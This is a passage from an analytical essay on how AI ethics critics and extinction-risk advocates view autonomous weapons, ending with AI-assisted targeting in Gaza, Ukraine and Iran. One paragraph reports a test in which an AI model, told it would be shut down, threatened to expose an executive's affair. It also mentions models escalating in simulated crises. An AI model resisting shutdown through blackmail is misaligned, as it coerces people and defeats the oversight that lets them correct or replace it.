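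According to one reader of Aguirre's essay, a 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found AI researchers much more positive about working for the Defense Department than the public protests implied. Another reader replied that the survey asked about battlefield uses but not directly about autonomous weapons, and that very few people had responded. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can be happy to take Pentagon money for disaster relief or logistics and still refuse to build a machine that picks out people to kill.

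Aguirre also cited a poll in which FLI asked leading AI researchers about a set of principles drawn up around its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. People who come to an FLI conference are not typical of the field, but the result is relevant here because many of them took extinction seriously.

### Doubts among people who fear extinction

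In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons. But some people who feared extinction from AI thought these weapons hardly mattered. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian told fellow members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, not to put any effort into a ban. When *Slaughterbots* came out, some viewers complained that it drew attention away from what they saw as the real danger, AI that improves itself without limit.

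That is the distraction argument with the two dangers swapped. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, which records their complaint, concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to cause human extinction. Even a global catastrophe would require several conditions, including drones that cost less than a dollar each and defences that fell behind.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, wrote his essay in November 2020 because he had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement were sceptical about the issue of autonomous weapons. He gave them three reasons to reconsider.

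Aguirre's first reason was that a weapons agreement would be practice for governing advanced AI, which would also require rival states to agree on limits. He thought weapons were the easiest place to learn how. Both problems involve arms races, secrecy and the risk of losing control. He wrote that in both, early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. This covers both Sharkey's fear of incompetent weapons and Sparrow's fear of competent ones.

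His second reason was that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction. He supposed that a factory could make them for $100 each. If half failed, each death would take two drones and cost $200, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, which he thought comparable to a nuclear strike and far cheaper to develop. His estimate accounts for the target's defences only if the 50% failure rate includes them, and nobody had made such a drone.

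The third reason was nuclear war, and it carried the most weight in his calculation. Suppose autonomous weapons save the lives of *N* soldiers in a conventional war but raise the probability of a nuclear war from *p* to *q*. If a nuclear war would kill *M* people, the weapons cost more lives than they save whenever

(*q* − *p*) × *M* > *N*.

Aguirre put *M* at between one and seven billion and *N* at tens of thousands at most. With *N* at 50,000 and *M* at one billion, the weapons do more harm than good if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000.

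The result depends on there being an increase at all. Aguirre argued that there would be, because each side would want its weapons to be unpredictable to the enemy, and machines reacting to each other would act too fast for people to step in. A sceptic thought there might be a decrease instead, since an incident that kills no soldiers gives a government less reason to retaliate. The sceptic also noted that armed conflicts involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. But the sceptic came to accept that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered more than some of the weapons' direct effects. The two then mainly disagreed about whether the weapons would raise or lower that risk and by how much, and neither had much evidence.

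The same person was unimpressed by the film because, three years later, nobody seemed to be developing drones like the ones in it, "suggesting it's really not so easy or useful". They added that cheap drones of that size could fly only about 100 metres, and that larger ones might take half an hour to spread out over a city, by which time people would have gone indoors. Aguirre answered that full-scale nuclear war and AI as capable as people had not happened either, and "that doesn't make the risk not real".

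The people in this exchange were used to thinking about extinction, yet one of them dismissed autonomous weapons because they had not appeared. AI ethics critics often dismiss extinction in the same way. Aguirre's answer works equally well against both arguments, which suggests that people on each side demand stronger evidence for the danger they already doubt.

Readers who saw the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss extinction risk, objected mainly to the treaty. One doubted that requiring human control would achieve much if it meant a man in an office pressing "confirm" every time. Stop Killer Robots raises nearly the same concern about targeting support systems, as does Sparrow about the pilot who trusts an icon on a screen. The same reader thought the first very powerful AI might well come from companies doing science or selling services, in which case a treaty about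 warfare would be the wrong tool. A bad treaty might also use up the goodwill that governments and companies would need for a better one.

Aguirre replied that agreements tend to make further agreements easier, and cited the ban on biological weapons as one that had left its industry better off. He would prefer a treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons, but doubted that anyone would have to choose. He also conceded that if private companies developed the technology and armies played only a secondary part, the work on weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting". Private companies have since built the most capable systems, which weakens his argument about practice but not the other two.

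## 2023 and 2024: critics reject extinction warnings and endorse the weapons ban

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the argument about extinction to a much larger audience. Over the next few months, people who feared extinction published two short texts, and AI ethics critics made many of their best-known remarks in response.

The first was an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in late March. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They questioned whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda and automate every job, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber,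 outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted measures that would be useful even if nobody ever built such a mind, including outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. Eventually 31,810 people signed. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter and that someone had maliciously added false names to an early version.

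The second text, a single sentence, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leader of Meta, where Yann LeCun worked, signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", and wanted conversations like those nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb.

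Human Rights Watch had been making the same argument about weapons for a decade, and it repeated its call for a ban on killer robots in March 2023, the month of the pause letter (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It admitted that they were "the plot of a hundred science fiction movies" but called the threat "very real", because many countries already used precursors such as armed drones and would take the next step unless a treaty stopped them. Both Human Rights Watch and FLI were asking governments to act before a technology caused its worst harm, but AI ethics critics responded angrily only to FLI.

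### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The first footnote in FLI's letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI can pose profound risks to humanity. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not want their work used this way. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

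They objected most to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that if people describe software as a mind, users will think there is a sentient being behind the text, trust the software too much, and blame it when something goes wrong, although "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The four listed harms that FLI had left out, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

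This principle seems to suit weapons well, since a company that sold a drone able to pick its own targets could not excuse itself by blaming the drone. But it conflicts with Robert Sparrow's argument that in some cases nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. If builders are always accountable, somebody can be held responsible for every killing, and governments might need only the kind of rules that the four authors recommended for chatbots. A supporter of a ban can reply that the people who should be held responsible may never be. For example, a manufacturer may deserve the blame for a massacre but escape it because nobody can recover the drone's records from a war zone.

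The principle also separates weapons from extinction less clearly than it seems to. FLI's signatories blamed people too, describing companies "locked in an out-of-control race" and asking them to stop. Gebru and colleagues called the same race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Both sides thought companies were behaving recklessly, but they disagreed about whether the result could be a machine that nobody controls. If a human deployer was enough to make these critics take a danger seriously, they should have been more interested in a scenario that starts with a reckless company.

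Some of their hostility was towards FLI itself. They called it a longtermist organisation, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They also objected to a footnote in which FLI had listed eugenics, along with human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. The four pointed out that eugenics had been doing harm since the 19th century and had never stopped.

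The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Gebru and colleagues were attacking, had also paid for *Slaughterbots*. Its list of open letters includes both the pause letter and a 2018 pledge, with 5,218 signatures, that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. Gebru and colleagues did not mention weapons, so their reply is not evidence that any of them supported a ban. But a critic who shared their opinion of FLI would need reasons to support a ban that did not depend on trusting FLI.

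### Joy Buolamwini's reasons

Buolamwini had worked with Gebru on Gender Shades, a study of bias in commercial face-analysis software. Her book *Unmasking AI* came out in October 2023, and MIT Technology Review published a passage from it about existential risk, or "x-risk". She opposed using AI in weapons because it could kill people, not because she thought superintelligent AI would threaten humanity. She wrote that governments worried about lethal AI could adopt the protections that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had long sought. She liked that the campaign addressed deadly uses of AI without assuming that anyone was about to create a sentient machine that would destroy humankind.

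Her main point was that a system does not have to be superintelligent to kill someone. Software that marks the wrong person as a suspect, or a self-driving car that tracks pedestrians badly, can already endanger a life. Her argument is good evidence that critics fear autonomous weapons because the weapons can do harm without being very capable.

Buolamwini was more specific about the danger when she spoke to Syed (2023), in *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*. She had seen a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back. She said such robots could be fitted with face recognition, and asked whether they would confuse civilians with combatants and which civilians they would label suspicious. The robots reminded her of the dogs used against enslaved people and the police dogs used against protesters.

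Buolamwini already had examples of armed officers acting on a false match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after face-recognition software misidentified her, and she had contractions in a holding cell. Three years earlier, the same force had arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after another false match. Buolamwini also worried about the US Transportation Security Administration's plan to make face scans the default in more than 400 airports, which she thought would get the public used to the technology and make later uses easier to introduce.

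A robot with a gun on its back is not an autonomous weapon if a person aims and fires the gun. Buolamwini also acknowledged that boarding gates and battlefields were "vastly different use cases". She was making a forecast, and said that as a researcher she thought about "the trajectory of this moving puck", so she cannot have rejected extinction scenarios simply because they are about the future. Anyone can check the steps in her forecast, because the robot, the gun, the software and the software's mistakes all existed.

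She told Syed that armed robots of this kind would be "extremely dangerous" even without any racial, gender or age bias, so better training data would not have satisfied her. She also called humans in the "last-minute loop" "tokenistic at best", so a treaty that only required a person to approve each shot would not address much of what she feared.

In January 2024 IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Buolamwini whether superintelligent AI threatened the human species. She replied that the x-risk she worried about was "the x-risk of being excoded"; "excoded" is her word for being harmed by AI systems. She mentioned lethal autonomous weapons and AI systems that can make "kill decisions", as well as systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and economic opportunity.

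When the interviewer asked about the species, Buolamwini talked about individual people. Her answer explains how autonomous weapons fit with the rest of her work. She sees a machine that shoots someone and a program that denies someone a kidney as doing the same kind of harm at different speeds. Her answer does not refute the fear of extinction, and she gave no reason in the interview to think that superintelligence was impossible.

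In the book passage she also made the distraction argument, and added that companies claiming to fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they said might cause it. FLI had asked the same companies for something similar seven months earlier, so she and FLI agreed more about what companies should do than about why they should do it.

### Critics who oppose military AI without asking for a ban

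In May 2023 Hinton left Google and warned that AI might become cleverer than people and learn to destroy them. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the foundation that runs the Signal messaging app, said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that she was disappointed. She said she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies when she was organising against Project Maven, or when Google was pushing out Gebru and Mitchell. Hinton had also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker answered that harm to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers could be existential for them. Buolamwini made a similar point in January 2024.

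Whittaker's remark about ghost stories was originally about chatbots. She said that when a system seems to listen and respond, people fall into "a kind of trance" and imagine that someone is there, like children who frighten each other with ghost stories until "it becomes hard to disbelieve". The interviewer then suggested that this was a distraction from real threats. Whittaker agreed, and dismissed the fears as "war-game hypotheticals about a thing that is largely kind of made up". Soon afterwards she told MIT Technology Review, in an article about existential risk that OODA Loop reposted, that "Ghost stories are contagious". The comparison therefore seems to cover extinction as well as chatbots.

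Whittaker gave two reasons for her disbelief. She said there was no evidence that large machine-learning models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. Her first reason does not answer safety researchers, because their scenarios do not require consciousness. Unplugging the servers would prevent those scenarios only if people could always switch off a very capable system in time, which the researchers doubt. Whittaker's low opinion of technology companies also weakens her second reason, because a company that profits from a dangerous system has a reason to leave it running.

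Whittaker accepted some predictions. She wanted to prevent harms "that are occurring today and likely to occur", and thought people could foresee who would use AI, and how, by studying the interests of the companies that control it. She talked about Maven in the interview but did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, are harsher about extinction warnings. Hanna's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023) called for regulation informed by research into real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) begins with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked experts for their p(doom), the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from zero to 90%. Bender and Hanna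 think such numbers come from "fantasy rather than data" and let powerful people feel like heroes while ignoring actual victims.

Bender and Hanna then describe people for whom they say doom has already arrived, including Williams and Woodruff, and teenage girls whose classmates use apps to make fake nude pictures of them. Their military example is the Gospel, a targeting support system that Israel used to expand its list of targets in Gaza. They say the software was "far from the only ingredient" in the destruction, but argue that it helped the army choose targets much faster and justify the choices. They condemn its use but do not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons.

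Bender and Hanna also connect exaggerated claims about machine minds to military money. In their history of the field, early AI researchers won Pentagon funding during the Cold War partly by arguing that people were not very complicated. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1956 that human beings were a kind of complicated machine. If that is so, an army can replace a soldier with circuits that are easier to control. On this account, the same belief makes extinction sound plausible and autonomous weapons sound sensible, so a critic who rejects it has a reason to dismiss the extinction warnings and oppose the weapons. Noel Sharkey had made a similar argument when he complained about the military's faith in science fiction.

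Alex Hanna (2024) took a different view of Lavender, another Israeli system, which marked people as suspected militants. Hanna wrote in a newsletter, *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War*, that "The technology is not the issue." Hanna's main objection was that the system gave an army an excuse for killing whole families and a way to do it on a larger scale. Its error rate mattered less to Hanna, as did whether the software used machine learning or a simple statistical formula. An Israeli commander had complained in a book that humans were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

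If Hanna is right, a treaty based on how much a weapon does by itself may miss the worst harm. Lucy Suchman has made a similar criticism of the debate about autonomy. Hanna's position supports the idea that critics care about the people who deploy AI, but it weakens the assumption that everyone who hates military AI wants the campaigners' treaty. Hanna looked instead for places to resist, such as Google's and Amazon's cloud-computing contracts with Israel.

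In May 2026, Bender and Hanna returned to extinction in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). They mocked a panel on which Senator Bernie Sanders and FLI's Max Tegmark had discussed the danger. Sanders wanted a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Their guest, policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, replied that nuclear weapons exist and that nobody thinks they have agency. She said talk of superintelligence shifts responsibility from the people who build and sell AI to an imaginary being. Bender added that governments make promises about their own conduct in nuclear treaties, but a treaty on superintelligence would require them to make promises about what companies do.

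None of the three mentioned autonomous weapons, but their arguments are easy to apply to them. Autonomous weapons pass Maréchal's second test, since people buy and launch them, but the weapons the campaign targeted when it began would have failed the first. Bender's argument supports a weapons treaty because armies belong to governments, but it is weaker than it sounds, since the ban on chemical weapons already applies to private companies.

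Tegmark had also described an experiment in which an AI system learned that an executive planned to shut it down, found evidence of the executive's affair in the company's email, and threatened to reveal it. Bender called this "interactive fiction" that Anthropic had played with its model Claude. The situation was invented, as she said, but the researchers were testing what the model would write in it, and the same model could send the same threat if it had access to a real email account. Bender also said that artificial superintelligence was "never gonna happen". When another panellist said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called the claim "bullshit", although AI does now write most of the code at those companies.

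If the critics' doubts depended only on the lack of a concrete mechanism, demonstrations like these should have made them a little less sure. The two podcast hosts instead disputed that the demonstrations were evidence at all. One podcast doesn't show how critics in general respond to evidence, especially when its hosts had invited listeners to laugh at the other side.

### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and military targeting

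In October 2024 Whittaker and two colleagues at the AI Now Institute made a more careful case about which dangers deserve attention in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024; not Roytburg and Miller's study of the same name). They argue that policymakers have concentrated on the hypothetical risk that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They say policymakers have neglected the use of these models by armies for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which is already killing people.

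They call the first danger hypothetical because it relies on an idea they consider unproven, that models trained with more computing power will develop unforeseen abilities. People who worry about these weapons then speculate that a sufficiently powerful model could make them easier to design or obtain.

Most of Khlaaf and colleagues' evidence concerns the remedies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological data. The three researchers observe that almost no existing model reached the threshold, and developers could build equally capable models with less computing power. The order therefore left out the models that armies were already using. Some experts wanted to stop companies from publishing their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.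 The three researchers thought this would not help much, because attackers can recover a model's training data and some of its weights just by sending it questions and studying the answers.

These are good objections to the rules, but they do little to show that the danger is unreal, since a danger can exist even if the threshold meant to catch it is badly chosen. If smaller models can do what large ones do, or if attackers can copy a model through its public interface, a terrorist would find it easier to get a dangerous one. Someone who feared AI-aided biological weapons could accept nearly all of the technical evidence and become more worried.

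To show that military targeting is an urgent concern, they cite three Israeli systems: the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They say these systems used personal data to make error-prone predictions and facilitated many civilian deaths in Gaza. They add that none of the three is a foundation model, but treat them as a precedent for what foundation models might do.

Their evidence about foundation models themselves is mostly of plans and sales pitches:

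| Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield | Somebody wanted to sell or use the technology this way |
| An advertisement by the contractor Primer for software that writes targeting reports from public sources | A company said it could do this |
| A presentation by Scale AI to US special forces about an "AI ammo-factory" | A company was looking for military customers |
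| Simulated crises in which off-the-shelf models often chose to escalate | Models behaved dangerously in a test |
| A demonstration that combined face search with a language model to infer a stranger's name and job | People could already identify strangers this way |

Only the last example records a foundation model contributing to harm. For the rest, the three researchers had to predict that armies would buy the products, trust them and kill the wrong people as a result. They also warned that hostile states might extract personal data from commercial models and use it to find targets, and that mistakes could cause escalation between nuclear powers. These predictions are reasonable, since the companies had announced their intentions and Israel had shown how an army might use such software, but several of them could fairly be called "hypothetical".

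The two dangers still differed in 2024. Targeting software had already contributed to many deaths, although it was software of another kind, while the paper's authors knew of no comparable deaths from weapons that AI had helped to make. A policymaker with limited time could sensibly start with targeting for that reason, without ignoring the other danger.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggested removing personal data from the material that companies use to train models, keeping military AI separate from commercial models, and requiring armies to be able to trace where a system's data and labour came from. They did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. They mentioned meaningful human control mainly to argue that the debate about it focuses on the officer who supervises the weapon and largely overlooks the workers who label its data. Any of those workers, they argued, could make mistakes or deliberately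 plant a weakness.

### The charge of a double standard

Someone who takes extinction seriously could accuse these critics of a double standard. They dismiss extinction as hypothetical but don't hold that objection against autonomous weapons, which were also hypothetical when the campaign began. They complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm, but a campaign about future weapons could also distract people from the piloted drones and targeting software that kill now. They accept an armed robot dog as a sign of where weapons are heading, but dismiss a model's attempt at blackmail as fiction. Supporters of a pre-emptive ban also say governments must act early because it will soon be too late, as Hendrycks did about advanced AI.

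Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) agrees with AI ethics reformers that there is "plenty already happening to cause concern". Its examples include racist policing, sexist hiring software and, "someday, killer robots". This places a future weapon in a list of present harms, where no one has to defend it as a forecast.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker against any one critic than against the group, because it combines statements by different people. Buolamwini brought up the robot dog, while Bender dismissed the blackmail. Whittaker, Bender and Hanna did not ask for a ban in these works, so they cannot be inconsistent about it, though Whittaker did rely on forecasts about military AI. Only Buolamwini clearly endorsed the ban and rejected the threat from superintelligent agents, so she most needs to answer the charge.

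Buolamwini rejects the leap from existing software to a machine that could destroy humankind, but she does not reject forecasts in general. An army that wants a robot dog to choose its own victims has to combine existing products and decide to use them. For AI to cause extinction in the way FLI fears, engineers would have to build something that can outwit everyone, and in 2023 Buolamwini saw no good reason to expect that. Whittaker's remarks support this distinction, since armies and companies, as with the 2018 forecast about drones, are easier to predict than a machine that nobody has built. Gebru and colleagues would add that forecasts about armies keep attention on those responsible, who can hide behind forecasts about digital minds.

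This answer justifies being more confident about the weapons than about extinction. It also means that the critics' real objection was always doubt about what AI can do, not that extinction is "hypothetical", and they would do better to say so. A critic who held that doubt in 2023 has to check it again as AI improves. The argument about responsibility does not need the same rechecking, but it concerns how people should talk about a danger, so it cannot show that the danger is small.

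The complaint about distraction is harder to assess. Hanna said on the podcast that extinction was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room", and blamed SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, for crowding out laws on discrimination, labour and copyright. But to show how much attention senators had paid to extinction, Bender said that Schumer had devoted one of nine forums to it, which left eight for other subjects.

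The critics' answer also leaves out the size of the harm. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 80 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from robot dogs. Bender and Hanna would reply that the 1% is made up, and it is hard to believe that any expert has measured the risk when their estimates range from zero to 90%. But a probability can be unknown without being close to zero. Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty even though it could not say how likely armies were to let machines choose whom to kill.

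## 2024 to 2026: AI targeting in current wars and the treaty talks in Geneva

By 2024, people debating military AI could cite its use in large wars. Most of the systems that outsiders have documented propose targets for people to approve. There is much less evidence of weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, which are the only weapons the treaty under discussion in Geneva would cover.

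### Which systems propose targets and which attack

In Gaza, the AI systems Gospel and Lavender proposed targets and Israeli officers decided whether to attack them. The Israeli army has described its systems as tools for analysts, who must check each target themselves. But six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, in an account that longform.social quotes, that staff treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision". If they are right, a person approved each target without doing much to check it.

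The Israeli army also used American commercial models, as the Associated Press reported in 2025. The AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, as saying this was the first confirmation that armies were using such models directly in war. In a later interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described a language model that confused "payment" with "payload" when translating intercepted Arabic. The error put people on a target list, though someone caught it.

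When Khlaaf and two colleagues wrote *Mind the Gap* in October 2024, most of their evidence about general-purpose models consisted of plans and sales pitches. They were right to expect armies to use these models. The translation error shows how such a model could get someone killed, though it apparently did not in this case.

In Ukraine, software mostly helps people find targets sooner. *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that AI shortens each stage of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, without replacing any of them. The ministry estimates that software can save analysts up to 90% of the time spent searching images for enemy positions and equipment.

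Many drones in Ukraine also fly without a constant link to a pilot. That alone does not make them autonomous weapons, because a pilot may have picked the target before the link broke. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a test in which Ukrainian drones were reportedly allowed to select, strike and kill targets with no human oversight. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. The government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field such weapons.

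A developer may exaggerate what drones can do, and a government in the Geneva talks has reasons to keep quiet about such a test. The claim is still more specific than the UN report on Libya in 2020, which described what a drone could do but didn't show that it had killed anyone autonomously. Other evidence would have to come from the drones' records or from people who took part in the test.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, which the software company Palantir had taken over after Google left. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, Maven recommended targets and an officer authorised the attacks. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon had confirmed using Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*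 cites reports that Maven identified more than 1,000 targets in roughly the first 24 hours, with Claude as its "reasoning mechanism".

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American side of the war, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Another commander, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. These officers were defending their own conduct, but even the military's critics have not shown that Maven launched an attack by itself.

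| System | War | What it does | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel and Lavender | Gaza | Propose targets | The Israeli army and its intelligence officers agree on this, but not on how well people checked |
| Commercial language models | Gaza | Translate messages that analysts use to choose targets | An Associated Press investigation |
| Image-recognition software | Ukraine | Finds and tracks possible targets | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
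| Drones in a reported test | Ukraine | Chose and attacked targets by themselves | One developer, in Small Wars Journal |
| Maven, with Claude | Iran | Proposes and ranks targets | American commanders and Vision of Humanity |

The value of an officer's approval depends partly on how long the officer has to decide. Vision of Humanity reports that the Pentagon wanted to reach 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and suggests that Cooper confirmed it had done so. But Cooper said only that processes which used to take hours or days now took seconds. He did not say that officers spent seconds on each target.

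In *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, chorrocks writes that work that once needed 2,000 analysts now needs twenty. If twenty people split a thousand targets equally over an eight-hour day, they would have just under ten minutes for each. An analyst could notice a playground in that time, but probably could not find out whether a building had changed hands since the last database update.

Militaries were under pressure to act faster before they had AI. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) describes the war as the latest stage in a long effort to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. An army with that aim would probably rush its analysts even with worse software.

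### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. Khlaaf gave a figure of 160 civilian casualties, which may include adults.

Nobody has established what part AI played in the strike. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

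The officials' explanations could all be true. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, it could have misled even an analyst working with paper maps. But an analyst with more time, or less trust in the software, might have checked a recent photograph. To find out whether AI made the strike more likely, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what it based the recommendation on, and what the officers looked at before they agreed.

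Such records may not exist. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, investigated an earlier strike with the British newspaper The Independent. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said the American military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes.

Robert Sparrow worried that in some cases nobody would deserve the blame for what an autonomous weapon did. In Minab, somebody may well deserve the blame, but the families and other outsiders cannot tell whether that is an analyst, a commander, a contractor or whoever failed to update the database. Khlaaf, speaking about AI systems generally, said that armies and companies often use them "to launder accountability".

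Better recognition would not always help, as an older strike shows. In 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim, and Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

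The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not learn from it who was inside or why they were there. Lucy Suchman and the other scholars who supported Google's employees had raised this problem in 2018. Manson reports that American forces had introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia the previous December.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. This finding weakens the claim that AI has already made war safer for civilians. It doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the list of strikes that used Maven is classified and the United States had loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017.

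### "Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain"

In July 2026, Airwars and the AI Now Institute published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive project meant to show how such mistakes happen. It follows one fictional attack through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. The stages do not copy any one country's procedure, but the two groups say that advanced armies already use every technology in the project, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

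In the story, an army is watching a town across the border. Its software scans satellite images for anything unusual and has flagged twelve sites in a month, one of them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the area. One of the phones sends a text message, and a language model's translation of it includes the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the translator on duty is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the translation. The phrase sets off an emergency procedure.

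The system then matches the phone to Christo, a man of 30. It has already given everyone in the town a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and it treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the reasons for his score. Christo shared posts that might support the enemy, made six calls to its members in two weeks, and passed near one of its bases three times. About 30% of his Facebook contacts belong to the enemy army. The analyst runs out of time, skips the rest and confirms the score.

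A drone goes to look. Its software detects trucks, people loading what it identifies as large boxes, and four figures it classifies as "military-aged males" from their size and walk. The analyst concludes that the boxes probably contain weapons and recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. In a small town at war, an ordinary man may have cousins in the army and drive past its base on his way to work. The threshold of seven doesn't show how often the system marks such men. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 200 fighters, and a score of seven correctly marks 90% of them but wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. The system would mark 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so nearly three out of four people on the list would be civilians, even though the system would classify most of the town correctly.

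Even if an army never relies on the score alone, it can still misidentify an innocent man, because the message, the calls, the journeys and the boxes in the story are not independent pieces of evidence. If they were, they would be unlikely to all point to him. The analyst reads the score in light of the translation, and then the boxes in light of the score, so an early mistake makes every later one easier to believe. The tendency to accept what a computer recommends, which researchers call automation bias, makes this worse.

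The attack is fictional, and its unlucky details, including the missing translator, were chosen for the story, so it cannot show how often real attacks go wrong. It is useful for explaining how a person can approve every step and still have little control over the result. Christo's army has no autonomous weapon, so a treaty limited to such weapons would not protect him.

### Disagreement about what to ban

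These wars have divided the campaign's supporters. Some think the wars prove the old forecast right. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Stop Killer Robots had earlier said there were no verified reports of weapons attacking without human approval. In November 2026 its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle".

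Van Rooijen's phrase covers the Gospel and Maven as well as a drone that picks its own victims, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it has been. Campaigners predicted machines that would attack without a person's decision, but in the best-documented deaths so far, people made the decisions with help from software. The reported Ukrainian test would be much better evidence for the forecast if somebody confirmed it.

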